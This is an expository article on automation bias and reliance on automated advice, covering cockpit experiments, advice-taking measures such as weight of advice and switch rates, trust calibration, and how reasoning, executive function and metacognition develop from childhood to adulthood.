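# Age differences in reliance on automated advice and in automation bias

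## Automation bias and how reliance on advice is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or over other evidence that contradicts it. Psychologists began using the term in the 1990s while studying airline cockpits, where computers had begun to calculate routes, detect faults and do much of the flying. Researchers now also apply it to medical software, satellite navigation and chatbots. Examples include a doctor accepting a program's wrong diagnosis and a twelve-year-old copying a wrong homework answer from a chatbot.

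It is still unclear whether people become more or less prone to automation bias as they grow up. To check a machine's advice, a person has to reason about the problem, judge how much to trust their own answer, remember when the machine was wrong before, and stay alert while it is right. These abilities mature at different times, so there is no particular reason to expect automation bias to follow a single curve from childhood to old age. Studies can also be hard to compare, because one may measure reliance by how often teenagers and adults agree with an adviser and another by how often the adviser changes their minds.

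### Errors in the cockpit

People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation from an automated aid, as when a driver turns down a flooded road because the navigation app shows it as open. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone relying on a spell-checker sends a letter with "form" in place of "from", a mistake the software did not underline.

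Omission errors can have serious consequences. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of why people use automation badly, Lee and See describe the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Much of the cockpit research came from Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. For *Automation bias* (1998), they and their colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which both kinds of error were possible. They attributed the errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

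Mosier and colleagues' definition includes an explanation for the bias. The plainer definition above leaves the cause open, which suits comparisons between ages better because a ten-year-old who accepts a wrong answer about photosynthesis may have skipped checking it or had no way to check it.

One experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, addressed that second possibility. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss things, and that the other instruments were always accurate.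 Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. About 23% obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

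Students still did better overall with the aid, making 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with it made 83.0 correct responses and students without it made 71.9. This gain of about 11 outweighed the roughly 6 extra errors they made on the 12 events where the aid failed. Automation bias tends to arise with aids that are right far more often than not, so a person who avoided it by ignoring the aid would usually do worse.

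Skitka set out two explanations for the commission errors. People may stop looking at the gauges once they have the computer's instruction, or they may see a gauge reading that conflicts with it and discount the reading. The first explanation concerns effort and attention, and the second concerns how a person weighs one source against another. Children may not get better at both at the same ages.

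Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use a separate term, complacency, for the drop in attention that comes from assuming a system is working. A night nurse who stops checking on a patient because the monitor has been quiet all week is complacent even if nothing goes wrong, but she makes an omission error only if something goes wrong and she misses it.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) placed these failures in a wider scheme of use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which includes both poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mostly to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the person who does the rest of it. If a school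 gave eleven-year-olds a chatbot and no way to check its answers, that might be abuse in this sense, however the children used it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See gave the field its most widely used definition of trust. It is an attitude: the expectation, under uncertainty and with something to lose, that an agent will help one reach one's goals. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output. (Researchers who study alarms often use the word more narrowly, for not acting while the alarm is silent.)

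Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology. A person's beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which is trust. The attitude shapes an intention, and if circumstances allow, the intention leads to an action, which is reliance. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on seems more bother than doing the job by hand.

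People's answers on questionnaires can differ from their behaviour. In the flight experiment, students with the aid guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught more of its failures than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%).

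People's own reports of how much they rely on advice are also unreliable. Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), asked 295 adults to say whether each of 80 faces was a real person or an AI-made image. Each face came with a written hint, supposedly from an AI or from other humans. Participants who said afterwards that they had always used the hints agreed with them on 49.7 faces on average, not the 80 expected if they had always used them.

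Trust still affects how people use advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made diagnoses with a simulated AI adviser and rated their trust in it after every case. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Higher trust therefore made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice but less likely to reject correct advice, so neither high nor low trust is good in itself.

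A person's trust in a source, or reliance on it, should match how reliable the source is, and this match is called calibration. Suppose one weather app is right about rain nine days in ten and another six days in ten. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home whenever either app forecasts a dry day is relying too heavily on the second. Lee and See also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in quality. The person without the umbrella has poor resolution because they treat both apps alike despite their very different accuracy. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of a system at the right moment. For example, a student might sensibly let a chatbot correct her grammar but not rely on it for dates, and a driver might stop trusting the satnav inside a long tunnel.

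Assessing whether people's trust is well calibrated requires knowing how good the system is. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 of the more than 1,000 papers found in its search. Its exclusions included studies that raised or lowered people's trust without relating it to what the system could do, because a rise in trust might be an improvement or a mistake. Likewise, if teenagers in a survey report trusting chatbots more than their parents do, that alone does not show which group is better calibrated.

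### Answer, see the advice, revise

In most experiments on advice, a participant answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. The adviser can be a person, a crowd or an algorithm. Often there is no real adviser, and the experimenters generate the advice themselves, which lets them control how often it is wrong. Some experiments add a stage after the final answer. For example, after each of 30 problems, Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants the correct answer and asked how much they now trusted the AI, so they could track how trust rose and fell with experience.

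When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears an adviser say 60, and settles on 55. They have moved 15 of the 20 sweets between their first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between the two. If the adviser had also said 40, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers cannot use such trials.

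Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. If a person and their adviser are about equally accurate and err independently, the average of their estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so moving 50% of the way would be sensible. Most people move less than that, which is usually called egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

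Psychologists who study advice mostly find that adults take too little of it, while those who study cockpits worry that operators take too much. Differences in the settings explain some of this. A participant estimating a quantity of sweets settles on an answer before seeing any advice, whereas Skitka's students had to operate a joystick at the same time and received the aid's advice before they answered.

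The weight of advice does not measure whether taking the advice was a good idea, which is an important limitation when comparing age groups. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 after advice of 60 has a weight of 0.75 however many sweets the jar holds. If it holds 58, the move cuts their error from 18 to 3, but if it holds 42, the move raises their error from 2 to 13. Averages also hide how individuals responded. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way to the advice, or from three who adopted it fully and seven who ignored it, and people often do adopt or ignore advice entirely.

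When the answer is a choice between options, participants cannot move part of the way toward the advice, so researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the adviser's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason split it in two. Their over-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the person switched to its answer, and their under-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a correct AI in which the person did not switch. With more than two options, a switch can raise the over-reliance rate without reducing accuracy, as when a doctor moves from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the AI.

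Some studies instead measure agreement, which is how often the final answer matches the adviser's. This is a much weaker measure because it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Pearson and colleagues could only measure agreement because their participants saw each hint alongside the face and never gave a first answer. Participants matched the hint on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and on 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong, with no significant difference between supposed AI hints and supposed human ones. Pearson and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that people used the hints strategically, following the good ones and dismissing many of the bad.

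The figures do not support that reading. The study's comparison figure for people who judged such faces without hints is 67% correct. Someone with that accuracy who ignored every hint would, on average, agree with 26.8 of the 40 right hints and 13.2 of the 40 wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, the hints moved about 3.5 answers towards the truth and about 4 away from it. Participants had some skill at judging faces, but there is little evidence that they could tell right hints from wrong ones.

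### Why total reliance does not show calibration

People can rely heavily on advice without relying on it well. For example, a user and an adviser might answer the same 100 two-choice questions, each get 70 right, and make their mistakes independently.

The user and the adviser are both right on 49 questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and both wrong on 9 (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). Because each question has only two options, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree on 58 questions and disagree on 42. Advice can help or hurt this user only on those 42. The adviser is right on 21 of them, where following the advice helps, and the user is right on the other 21, where following it hurts.

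| What the user does when they disagree | Helpful advice followed | Misleading advice followed | Answers switched | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 0 | 70 |
| Switches without telling good advice from bad | 55% | 55% | 23.1 | 70 |
| Switches with some discernment | 70% | 40% | 23.1 | 76.3 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 42 | 70 |

The two middle users both switch on 55% of disagreements. One gains 11.55 correct answers by switching and loses 11.55, so her score stays at 70. The other gains 14.7 and loses 8.4, ending with 76.3. If *h* is the share of helpful advice that a user follows and *m* is the share of misleading advice, the final score is 70 + 21 × (*h* − *m*) and the switch rate is (*h* + *m*)/2. Because the score depends on the difference between the two shares and the switch rate depends on their average, either can rise while the other stays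 the same. Agreement doesn't distinguish the two middle users either, because both end up agreeing with the adviser on about 81 of 100 questions.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave adults in an online experiment advice from simulated AI advisers that were right 70% of the time. Participants made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. With one adviser, people predicting income switched to the adviser's answer in 54% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people predicting reoffending. The income group followed 59% of the right advice and 51% of the wrong advice, a gap of 8 points. The reoffending group followed 36% and 27%, a gap of 9 points. The income group therefore relied on the advice much more, but the two groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong.

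The two-choice example assumes that the person and the machine make mistakes independently. In practice, both tend to get hard questions wrong, which leaves fewer disagreements and less to gain from handling them well. Experiments that present only wrong advice can measure *m* but not *h*, so a participant who rejects all advice gets the same perfect score as one who can spot errors.

### What can look like an effect of age

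In an experiment, twelve-year-olds might switch to a machine's answer more often than adults do for several reasons other than being more credulous.

The most important factor in comparing age groups is ability at the task. An adviser might be right on 70 of 100 questions, while a child working alone would get 60 right and an adult 80. If their mistakes are independent of the adviser's, the child disagrees with the adviser on 46 questions, and the adviser is right on 28 of them. The adult disagrees on 38, and the adviser is right on only 14. If both always follow the adviser, the child's score rises from 60 to 70 and the adult's falls from 80 to 70. A higher switch rate in the child is therefore sensible. Ability can also make the adult look more reliant. If each follows half of the misleading advice, the adult loses 12 correct answers and the child 9, because the adult had more correct answers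 to lose.

Researchers can adjust the difficulty so that every age group answers about the same share correctly, but many do not. Ability can also vary with age among adults. In the face experiment, Pearson and colleagues found that older participants were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, so a test of whether age affected the use of hints would first have to account for this difference in ability.

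Experience with the technology could also explain apparent age differences in reliance. Lee and See report a 1996 finding by Victor Riley that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students who were less familiar with it. Working pilots are mostly older than students, so comparing the groups by age alone might suggest that reliance increases with age, when the difference probably came from the pilots' experience.

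Experience overlaps with birth cohort, the generation a person belongs to. Someone who is 15 in 2026 was about 11 when chatbots became widely available, and someone who is 45 was already past 40. If they treat a chatbot differently, the cause may be their difference in age or the fact that only one of them grew up with chatbots. A study that tests both in the same year cannot separate these explanations. Following the 15-year-olds until they are 25 would hold their year of birth fixed, but chatbots would also have changed by then, probably a great deal.

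Sometimes several of these problems occur in the same study. *The weight of advice in older age* (Bailey, Ebner and colleagues, 2021) compared 57 adults aged 18 to 37 with 56 aged 62 to 84 on a task that involved estimating rents. The later meta-analysis lists an average weight of advice of 0.43 for the younger group and 0.58 for the older one. It also lists the younger group as students, with a mean age of 19.5, who took part for course credit, and the older group as paid in cash. The older adults may well have been more open to advice, as other work suggests, but they also differed from the students in occupation, payment and generation, and quite possibly in how much they knew about rents.

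The 61 laboratory studies that Wischnewski and colleagues counted had only 72 participants on average, and the smallest had eight. An experiment with 36 teenagers and 36 adults has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about two thirds of a standard deviation. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with one adviser, the switch rate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so the two age groups would have to differ by about 20 points to give an experiment of that size an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference between small groups is therefore weak evidence that they are alike, and a large difference between small groups is quite likely overestimated.

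The last problem is that the adults in these studies are often students. In Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, 29 of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited students, and Skitka's eighty participants were all undergraduates. Participants from online panels were older, averaging 34 years in Pearson and colleagues' study and 44.5 in Tsuchiya and Baba's. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of advice-taking found no effect of age, but it compared the average ages of adult samples, many of them student samples. Bailey and colleagues also cite studies in which advice-taking falls from early childhood through adolescence and rises again after 65, age ranges that their own data mostly leave out. When undergraduates stand in for adults in a comparison with fifteen-year-olds, the two groups may be only five years apart. If the ability in question is still developing at 20, a small gap between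 them could hide a larger one between fifteen-year-olds and people of 35.

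## How reasoning matures from childhood to early adulthood

Some abilities mature later than others. On tests of memory and mental control, most people come close to their adult scores by 18. On measures of patience and resistance to social pressure, average scores in many countries keep rising through the twenties. A student checking a chatbot's answer may need both kinds of ability. Memory and mental control help her work out whether the answer is right, and patience makes her more likely to try when it is late and the homework is due in the morning.

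### Memory and mental control

Executive function is the set of mental abilities that keep thought and action directed at a goal. They include working memory (holding information in mind while using it), inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and switching between tasks. A student who checks a chatbot's algebra has to remember its answer while doing the problem herself, resist copying it down, and move back and forth between the two solutions.

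*A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of how these abilities develop. The researchers combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35, with 23 measures from 17 tasks. In the Stroop task, for example, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to answer "blue". Accuracy rose by an average of 0.14 standard deviations a year between ages 10 and 15, but by only 0.02 a year between 18 and 20. More than 95% of the improvement detected between ages 8 and 35 came before 18.

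The tasks also improved largely together. On average, a single score combining a person's other tasks accounted for about three quarters of the age differences on any one task. Abilities were less unified in *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a study that followed Chinese adolescents from 10 to 18. In that sample, inhibition, switching and memory updating were three separate abilities from about 11 to 15, after which inhibition and switching merged.

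Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues measured about 90% of their participants only once, so some of the differences between ages could be differences between generations. The two smaller datasets that followed people over time showed much the same curve, which makes that explanation less likely.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries*, Folker, Bertrand and colleagues (2025) tested 1,093 people in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Thailand and the United States at about ages 10, 14, 17 and 21. In the Tower of London test, participants moved balls between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. Average scores, out of 4, were 1.89 at age 10, 2.12 at 14, 2.37 at 17 and 2.50 at 21. On a working memory test scored out of 8, the averages at the same ages were 6.13, 6.59, 7.14 and 6.87. Stroop accuracy was 85%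 at 10 and 89% at both 14 and 17.

Growth therefore slowed on two of the three tasks, but this is weak evidence that the abilities had stopped growing. The last round of testing took place after the COVID-19 pandemic began, some sites could not take part, and some participants did the tests on their own computers. The working memory and Stroop tests were also fairly easy. A 17-year-old who already scores 7 out of 8 has little room to improve, and a harder test might have shown further gains.

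Individuals vary widely around these averages. If Tower of London scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen 10-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 17-year-old about three times in ten. Average scores also differed greatly between places. Ten-year-olds averaged about 2.05 in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and about 1.24 in Kisumu, Kenya. That gap is larger than the whole sample's average gain between 10 and 17, although the Kenyan teenagers improved quickly and their fitted trend had caught up by 17. The samples were not nationally representative, and Folker and colleagues found no consistent pattern by country or national income.

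### Patience and social pressure

In a study of just over 900 people aged 10 to 30, logical reasoning and memory matured by 16 but self-control matured only in the twenties, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*. To test whether this pattern held outside the West, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) compared reasoning ability with psychosocial maturity in more than 5,200 people of the same ages in 11 countries, in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*. Psychosocial maturity covers self-restraint, resistance to social pressure and regard for future consequences.

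Icenogle and colleagues measured what they called cognitive capacity with three tests: repeating digits in reverse order, a working memory task, and naming as many words as possible in a minute. Their measure of psychosocial maturity had four parts:

- a questionnaire about resisting peer influence
- choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later
- a card game in which players have to learn which decks lose money
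- the time a person waited before making a first move in the Tower of London

Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. In the pooled sample, psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line up to age 30. The pattern for cognitive capacity was similar in almost every country, with Jordan the clearest exception, but psychosocial maturity varied much more. It levelled off in the twenties in the United States, fell after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant relationship with age in Jordan or Kenya. Reaching maturity in the twenties is therefore an average pattern across countries that differ, and it may partly reflect what each society expects of young people.

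The age at which people seem to mature also depends on what researchers count as maturity. Icenogle and colleagues counted the pause before the first move in the Tower of London puzzle as self-restraint, while Folker and colleagues counted perfect solutions to the same puzzle as executive function. Folker and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis of 10- to 30-year-olds in 11 countries that combined the Stroop task, the Tower of London and a planning questionnaire. Combined scores levelled off between 23 and 26, whereas Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues estimated that executive function matures between 18 and 20. The safest reading is that basic memory and control are close to adult levels by the late teens, and that habits such as planning ahead and waiting take longer in most places.

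These tests don't measure knowledge. A 16-year-old can have an adult's working memory but know too little chemistry to notice that a chatbot has balanced an equation incorrectly.

### A quick answer and a check

Many psychologists hold a dual-process account of reasoning, in which one process is fast and nearly effortless and the other is slow and deliberate. They disagree about how the two interact, as *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation* explains. In one version, the fast process supplies a default answer, which the slow one may or may not correct. In another, both run at the same time. Either way, a person can give a wrong first answer even when they are able to check and correct it.

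Psychologists can test reasoning with questions that invite a wrong first answer. If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people think "first", but the answer is second. This question is from a nine-item test for children used in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*. The 142 children who took it were in kindergarten to sixth grade, with an average age of about eight and a half, and averaged 2.8 correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that some children may have answered wrongly because they lacked knowledge that a question assumed.

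In a recent experiment, Laura Charbit and colleagues at Université Paris Cité separated pupils' quick answers to probability puzzles from their checking of those answers. They tested more than 300 pupils, about half around 12 years old and the rest around 17 (Petrova, 2026, *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*). In one puzzle, a person picked at random from a study of 995 accountants and five clowns is funny, and pupils had to decide whether that person was an accountant or a clown.

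A funny person in this group is more likely to be an accountant than a clown, even though the word "funny" suggests a clown, because there are 995 accountants and only five clowns. If all five clowns but only one in ten accountants were funny, the group would contain five funny clowns and about 100 funny accountants, so a funny person picked at random would be an accountant about 95% of the time. "Clown" would be the better answer only if clowns were more than 199 times as likely as accountants to be funny.

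Each pupil answered twice. The first time, they had three seconds to answer while keeping a grid of symbols in memory, which left little attention for working anything out. They then saw the puzzle again with unlimited time and could change their answer. The 17-year-olds did better than the 12-year-olds on the quick answers, and they improved further when they had time to think. The 12-year-olds did about equally badly both times.

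Among 17-year-olds, those with higher scores on a general ability test were the most likely to correct a wrong first answer when given extra time. Adults with high ability scores tend to solve such reasoning puzzles immediately, but among the 17-year-olds ability was not strongly linked to getting the first answer right. Among 12-year-olds, ability did not significantly predict whether the first or the later answer was correct.

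Telling a 12-year-old to take more time over a chatbot's answer may therefore achieve little if the child doesn't know what to look for. A 17-year-old may benefit more from the same instruction. But age is only part of the explanation, because the older pupils had also had five more years of school mathematics. Charbit and colleagues suggest that practice gradually turns rules that once took effort into quick and accurate first answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about harder problems. It included the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost, say, $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, though most people's first thought is 10.) Too few pupils of either age solved it for the researchers to analyse the results.

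Checking a first answer also depends on feeling that it might be wrong, and people's sense of their own certainty develops at its own pace.

### Calm and pressured judgement

Psychologists often distinguish "cold" cognition, which is calm, unhurried reasoning, from "hot" cognition, which is judgement under emotion, excitement or social pressure. Icenogle and colleagues suggest a legal age boundary of 16 for decisions in which time pressure, emotion and coercion are unlikely to interfere, and of 18 or older for decisions in which they may.

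These results suggest that teenagers and adults should differ little in how they use automated advice when they have time and are alone, and more when they are under time or peer pressure. If a 16-year-old alone on a free afternoon asks a chatbot which of two newspaper articles is more accurate, she has time to read both, and her ability to compare them should be close to an adult's. If she asks at eleven at night, with an essay due in the morning and friends in a group chat who have already accepted the answer, she also has to put up with a delay and risk disagreeing with them. Checking takes ten minutes now for a benefit that comes later, much like the choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one next month.

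This remains a prediction, because Icenogle and colleagues did not put anyone under pressure. Staff tested participants individually, and much of the evidence about peers came from a questionnaire. People who say they can resist their friends may not do so when the friends are there. Resisting a friend may also be a different skill from resisting a machine's advice.

Charbit and colleagues imposed time pressure, and the older pupils still had an advantage. But the experiment had no adult group, so it cannot show whether 17-year-olds lose more accuracy than adults when they have to hurry.

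Edelson and Reyna (2021), in *How fuzzy-trace theory predicts development of risky decision making*, raise a different objection to "hot" tasks. In the card game that Icenogle and colleagues adapted, players must learn which decks lose money. A low score could mean that a player is drawn to risk, learns slowly or does not mind uncertainty. Edelson and Reyna also point out that calm judgements of risk and benefit in the laboratory often predict teenagers' real risk-taking at least as well as measures of impulsiveness do. If so, how teenagers think about a choice when calm matters even for what they do when they are not calm.

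### Biases that grow with age

So far, older participants have mostly done better, but Edelson and Reyna's account, fuzzy-trace theory, predicts that adults will be more biased than children on some problems. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed the theory, which holds that people form several mental versions of the same information at once. The verbatim version keeps exact words and numbers, and the gist version keeps the general meaning. Both become more accurate between childhood and young adulthood, but people rely more on gist as they get older and gain experience.

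Framing problems show what can happen as a result. They present two versions of a choice with the same outcomes, described as gains in one and losses in the other. In the first version below, a person starts with nothing, and in the second, they start with $60.

| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Exact comparison | Gist comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Win $20 | 1/3 chance of winning $60, 2/3 chance of winning nothing | $20 against 1/3 × $60 = $20 | Win something, or perhaps win nothing |
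| Losses | Lose $40 | 2/3 chance of losing $60, 1/3 chance of losing nothing | $40 against 2/3 × $60 = $40 | Lose something, or perhaps lose nothing |

In both versions the sure option leaves the person with $20, and the gamble leaves them with $60 one time in three and nothing otherwise. Someone who compares the exact amounts has no reason to choose differently in the two versions. Someone who relies on gist will take the sure $20 in the first version, because they prefer getting some money for certain to possibly getting none. In the second version they will gamble, because they prefer a chance of losing nothing to a certain loss. This switch is the framing effect, and it is a bias because only the description has changed.

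Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave risky-choice problems with different framings to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The youngest children attended to the differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, but older children did. Traditional theories, which hold that children move from intuition towards calculation as they develop, predict that framing effects shrink with age. *How Decision Making Develops* (2024) adds that experimenters can produce the same change in a single session by encouraging people to think in exact or in general terms. This supports the claim that the bias is caused by reliance on gist, the general meaning of a problem, because age groups could also differ in many other ways.

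Development through adolescence is less simple. Edelson and Reyna describe a 2011 experiment comparing adolescents with an average age of 15.5 and young adults averaging 19.7. When the rewards were large, adolescents were more likely than adults to reverse the usual pattern and gamble for gains. Edelson and Reyna explain that adolescents find large rewards especially attractive and still give exact amounts more weight than adults do. Other experiments using different framing tasks have found different age trends, and *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences* attributes this partly to the tasks. Framing effects have been found to grow with age, but not on every task.

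Edelson and Reyna give other examples of biases that grow with age. Adults donate more to help one named child than a group that includes the same child, while children give more to the group. Adults are also more prone to some false memories. After hearing a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "tired", an adult is more likely than a young child to falsely remember hearing "sleep", because the word fits the gist of the list.

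Fuzzy-trace theorists see reliance on gist as a sign of maturity because it protects adults from mistakes worse than the inconsistent choices about $20 that it causes in the laboratory. The chance of disaster from a single drunken drive is low and the convenience is real, so someone who carefully weighed the amounts might decide to drive. An adult who sees the choice as "some risk of killing someone, or none" leaves the car behind.

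Fuzzy-trace theory competes with the dual-systems account, which Laurence Steinberg, one of Icenogle's co-authors, helped to develop. According to that account, teenagers take more risks than children or adults because their attraction to rewards peaks while their self-control is still growing. Edelson and Reyna reply with a 2015 set of meta-analyses by Defoe and colleagues, in which adolescents took more risks than adults in laboratory tasks, but not more than children. When the analysis accounted for whether a task offered a sure option, children took more risks than adolescents. These results count against a teenage peak in risk-taking, at least in laboratories. They support fuzzy-trace theory less strongly than Edelson and Reyna suggest, because the presence of a sure option made a significant difference in only one of the three comparisons that tested it.

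Fuzzy-trace theory could apply to automated advice, though its predictions there are uncertain. After a month with a homework chatbot, an adult might remember the gist, that "it's nearly always right", and forget that its two mistakes were both about dates. A child who relies more on exact detail might remember the mistakes and distrust the next date. But the child's exact memory is no better than the adult's, so she might just as easily have forgotten them. The adult might also remember a more useful gist, such as "don't trust it on dates". What people hear about a source can also affect how much they trust it, and adults sometimes keep following a mistaken instruction longer than younger people do, even after experience contradicts it.

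None of these researchers gave participants advice from a machine. Their results suggest that a 17-year-old can usually check an answer better than a 12-year-old can, but they give no reason to expect bias in general to fall with age. People who are able to check an answer also may not do so. Skitka's undergraduates were probably near their adult peak on working memory tests, and they still followed most of the automated aid's wrong instructions.

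## Knowing when one's own answer is likely to be right

People who disagree with an adviser can sometimes check which answer is right. Often they don't have time to check or don't know how, and can only judge whether they or the adviser is more likely to be wrong. This requires some idea of how reliable the adviser is and how likely their own answer is to be right. Psychologists call judgements about one's own answers metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

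### When to switch to the adviser's answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A student's answer has probability *c* of being right, an adviser's has probability *r*, and the two make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Either the student is right and the adviser wrong, with probability *c*(1 − *r*), or the student is wrong and the adviser right, with probability (1 − *c*)*r*. Once they have disagreed, the probability that the student's answer is right is therefore

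c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

This is more than a half when *c*(1 − *r*) is larger than (1 − *c*)*r*. Expanding both sides gives *c* − *cr* and *r* − *cr*, so the condition is that *c* is larger than *r*. The student should keep her answer when *c* is larger and switch when *r* is larger.

If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a student whose answer had a 90% chance of being right, that chance falls to 0.27/0.34, or 79%. She should be less sure, but she should keep her answer. If her answer had a 60% chance of being right, the chance falls to 0.18/0.46, or 39%, and she should switch.

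Someone who follows this rule treats the same adviser differently from one question to the next, and how much she gains depends on how well she knows which of her answers are doubtful. In the earlier example of 100 two-choice questions, the user and the adviser each got 70 right. Suppose the user had a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 history questions and guessed on 50 chemistry questions, with a 50% chance on each. The table shows the results for four students who have this same knowledge but differ in how confident they feel.

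| Confidence in history answers | Confidence in chemistry answers | What she does when the adviser disagrees | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | Keeps her history answers, switches on chemistry | 80 |
| 70% | 70% | Has no reason to prefer either answer | 70 |
| 95% | 75% | Never switches | 70 |
| 65% | 45% | Always switches | 70 |

Only the student with accurate confidence benefits from the advice. The student who feels 70% sure of every answer has the right confidence on average but can't tell which answers are weak. The student who feels 95% sure in history and 75% sure in chemistry knows that chemistry is her weaker subject, but she is too confident in both to take any advice.

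Some AI advisers give a confidence score with each answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) showed that a user should keep her own answer unless the score implies that the AI is at least as likely to be right as she is. A less accurate AI can then help her more than a more accurate one, if its scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A user who is only guessing should accept every answer, so only the AI's overall accuracy matters to her.

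A ten-year-old who knows nothing about photosynthesis is in that position. She is sensible to accept everything a fairly reliable chatbot tells her about it, even though she will sometimes accept a mistake.

### Average confidence and metacognitive efficiency

The table shows two ways confidence can go wrong, which researchers measure separately. A person's average confidence can be too high or too low for their actual accuracy, and their confidence can be a poor guide to which of their answers are right.

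How well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is difficult to measure because it depends on how good the person is at the task. On an easy test, most people feel sure of the answers they know and notice the occasional guess. On a nearly impossible test, every answer feels like a guess, even the correct ones. So if an adult and a child take the same test, the adult may seem to have better self-knowledge only because the test is easier for her.

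Metacognitive efficiency measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, adjusted for how well they do the task. Researchers measure task performance with *d′* ("d-prime"), which is how well a person can tell the two options apart. Someone who is guessing has a *d′* of 0, and someone who is right 70% of the time, with no preference for either option, has a *d′* of about 1.05. Researchers then use the person's confidence ratings to calculate meta-*d′*, the *d′* that would produce the observed separation if confidence drew on all the information that went into the answers. Efficiency is meta-*d′* divided by *d′*.

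An efficiency of 1 means that someone's confidence is as informative as expected from their performance, and 0 means that it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. If someone is right 70% of the time and has an efficiency of 0.5, their confidence ratings are about as informative as those expected from someone who is right only 60% of the time.

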